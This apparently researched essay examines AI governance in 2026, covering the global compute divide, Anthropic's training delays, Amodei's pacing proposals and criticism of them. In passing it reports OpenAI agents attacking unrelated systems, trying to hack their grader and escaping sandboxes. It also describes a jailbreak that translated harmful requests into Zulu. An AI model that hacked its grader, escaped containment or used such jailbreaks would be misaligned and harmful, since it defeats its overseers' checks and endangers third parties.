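Most governments have no frontier AI developers to slow down or speed up. The US has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a preliminary UN scientific panel report described in Dickinson's *AI explained*. The remaining tenth is spread among countries with almost 80% of the world's people.

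The panel, which has 40 experts from every region, published its report shortly before governments met in Geneva in July 2026. The experts give weight to both benefits and risks. Doctors are already using AI to find breast cancer earlier, and health workers are getting advice from it in local languages, but criminals are using it for fraud and cyberattacks. The experts also describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which the technology may have changed by the time there is enough evidence for a rule. More than 40 sets of AI principles and governance frameworks already exist, but hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

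A poor country may reasonably put access to AI first. A clinic without a doctor could gain a great deal from a model that rich countries already consider old, and the country's government can't affect how fast newer models arrive. The country is more likely to be held back by a lack of electricity, computing power, trained staff and data in its own languages than by a lack of newer models. Slower frontier development would do little to slow the spread of such uses, so a government can want access without wanting the US and China to race.

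These countries would still suffer if a model built elsewhere helped start a pandemic. They have little influence over that risk, since they often depend on AI they can't build, inspect or adapt. In September 2026 developing countries used a UN meeting to ask for a bigger say in AI's future, and Singapore, which is rich but small, proposed a UN convention on AI safety, according to headlines in The Straits Times. A convention would need American and Chinese support to affect frontier development, and the White House has generally opposed global rules.

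Local testing could help with both access and safety. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into less widely used languages, such as Zulu. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but companies still have the least data and the fewest testers in these languages. If a South African team tested models in Zulu, it could tell clinics which ones give reliable advice and find gaps in the safeguards that attackers anywhere might use.

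## How have AI companies weighed benefits against risks?

Where governments have set no limits, AI companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept. In 2026 the heads of several leading American companies asked to be slowed down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training. The delays were short, so their value depends mostly on what the companies did with the time.

### What a company controls

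A company decides when to train a new model, when to release it, whether to withhold it from some customers, and how to divide staff and computing power. Delaying training is probably the hardest of these choices commercially. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one starts late, a rival may already be selling something better. A new model also helps with research, so delaying it may delay later models too.

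Delaying a release annoys customers. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), businesses plan their software around predictable schedules, and Anthropic had released new models in September, October and November.

A company that withholds a model loses sales but can still use the model for its own research. It might therefore profit from a model it considers too dangerous to sell, which weakens the link between safety and revenue. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

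Moving staff and chips to safety work slows product development, and even at Anthropic, safety research gets only about 6% of research compute. Shareholders now add to the pressure on the company to favor products. Its shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record.

### How Amodei came to favour a slowdown

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He said he usually talked about risks instead because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. This argument favours working on risks, where extra effort would make more difference, even for someone who expects enormous benefits.

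Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was mostly about the dangers of AI. But in a passage quoted by Lawfare, he argued that governments should "intervene as surgically as possible". He also thought it unrealistic to stop AI or even slow it down much, because if one company held back, other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on.

By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down.

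One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The evaluation group METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

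The other was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

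He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough to teach researchers much about those dangers. Today's models show such behaviour, so he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he is inconsistent, but it is a little too convenient. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to train inspectors and write laws, and companies could have used it to improve their security. Much of that work is still unfinished.

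### Why slow down but not stop?

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access to companies. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The law would let the government block training or deployment when safeguards hadn't kept up with capabilities.

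He continues to oppose a general pause. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever stopped believing it could be built safely.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the case against Anthropic stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic dropping out doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

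The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that only one company's AI matters. If Anthropic and two rivals build equally dangerous models, Anthropic's presence doesn't remove the danger from the other two. It might add to the danger by making them hurry. For the argument to work, Anthropic has to either get far enough ahead to protect everyone or make its rivals more careful.

Amodei relies mainly on the second possibility, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field.

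Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best practices are inadequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

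### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei announced several voluntary steps with his November essay:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its progress on security and alignment is unsatisfactory.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.
- As an experiment, it won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days.
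- It is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that build models to safety and security, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

It also limited its own use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the training delay.

Existing models stay on sale, so customers lose nothing they already have. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but that is poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing. Anthropic also disclosed that day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but investors may have taken it as a sign of how strong the next products would be.

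Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining models would spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway and could call that a pause. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could check, and Anthropic has started working with some, but the public still has only the company's account of its original schedule.

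### Are these steps too small to matter?

The training delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median effect of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model.

The project models how AI speeds up AI research and estimates how long dangerous capabilities would be delayed if one pretraining run started six weeks late while other research continued. The inputs are uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of estimates, and the published figure is the middle one. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

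A delay of two to three days is only about 5 to 7% of six weeks, whereas Amodei says smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The two statements may be compatible, because Amodei is presumably talking about the next model and the forecasters about capabilities that might arrive several models later. By then, a company that kept improving its methods could have caught up.

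The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects full automation of that research to arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day rule would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

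None of these delays would undo the recent acceleration. A company developing AI twice as fast as last year would have to stop for half of each year to return to last year's average pace.

A short delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it well. Even if every future cure came three days late, cutting extinction risk by about 0.006 percentage points would save as many of the people alive today as the delay would kill. Six weeks spent making a model much harder to steal might well achieve that, though nobody has measured the effect.

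The staff transfers may matter more than the delay. If Olson's rough estimate of one planeload of safety workers is right, adding 100 people would increase their number by about a third. Many of the new people will need time to learn the work, but they can keep doing it after January.

### The case for a much longer slowdown

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would have to be international.

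The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind, and look for ways to slow China down.

This is more practical than a promise to stop forever, because the US could abandon the pause if negotiations failed. But governments rarely finish arms control talks within four to eight months, the project's estimate of the American lead. China could also keep negotiating while it caught up. The claim that safety will take many years is a judgment, as is Amodei's claim that a year or two would help greatly.

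They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would block models whose safety hadn't kept pace with their capabilities, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power used for AI research. A cap doesn't require officials to decide whether a particular model is safe, a judgment Lifland thinks will always be contested while risk assessment is so immature. But a cap would slow research on harmless models too.

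### What other companies have promised

AI company employees supported pacing before most of their bosses endorsed it. In July, 1,134 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei signed, as did several companies' chief scientists and co-founders.

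The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes the criticisms that followed, including that the signatories were naive about China and wanted the US government to stop work they could stop themselves. The last criticism is unfair to an ordinary engineer, who can only resign, but much fairer to a chief executive.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Their concrete commitments since then have varied widely.

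OpenAI has paused some training, but only after safety failures. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September its agents escaped again despite the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack, and it paused training a second time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. The company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

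In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also want companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Companies can measure this cheaply, but two models with the same score might differ greatly in how well they hack, because much of that skill comes from later training. OpenAI also hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen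 to a company that broke it.

Google DeepMind has committed to less. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chair, backed the September call, and in November he endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", but that statement doesn't oblige Google to delay anything.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the September call. But xAI's August 2025 risk framework would let it deploy a model that lied in almost half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A standard that loose is unlikely to delay many releases. xAI did sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code.

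Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta's own framework, published in February 2025, promises to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company can't reduce the danger. That is a stronger promise than one tied to a loose test score, but Meta decides when it applies. Mark Zuckerberg has also retreated somewhat from Meta's policy of publishing model weights, writing in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it made open.

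### Paying for benefits directly

Companies can also spread AI's benefits without training a stronger model. Google DeepMind and a European research institute offer free access to more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a specialised AI system, and over three million researchers have used them. Few choices in AI policy involve so little trade-off between benefits and risks, because the database helps people design drugs and does little to speed up frontier AI.

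The OpenAI Foundation made the largest promise in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, without giving a deadline. The following March it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on a wider set of programmes, including research on Alzheimer's disease and open health data. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

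The foundation can support both aims, but its wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, so it will have more to give if OpenAI grows quickly. That is an awkward position for a nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the company's safety.

### Would regulation protect the companies asking for it?

President Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that testing and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

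The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's compute spending at its late-2026 rate, but 5% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $20 million could not pay it, but Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt that start-up. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether similar exemptions in state laws really spare them, perhaps because larger customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

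In September, Sacks also objected to companies seeking an approval process that would supersede product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei's November plan would leave existing liability in place and let states pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas a company seeking protection from liability and state regulation would normally ask for the opposite.

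The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) compares AI regulation with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could compete and never approved a new major one in 40 years. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which sets safety rules. Many new airlines started under those rules after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. An AI regulator would do much less damage to competition if Congress let it set safety rules but not decide who can compete.

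The charge is harder to answer for speed limits. Sacks told companies to stop asking for exemptions from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Amodei does say that some useful coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult, and that pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A 90-day wait for every company would delay the leaders but preserve their lead, and a challenger that hoped to catch up by automating its research would have to wait too.

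Sacks would rather the companies slowed down voluntarily, while Amodei wants a law that binds them all. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects that the big companies wrote the rules themselves, so they don't need to capture them. Congress could answer much of that objection by setting the speed limit itself, with advice from people outside the companies, and by applying it only to models at or beyond the current frontier. Smaller companies could then catch up while the leaders waited.
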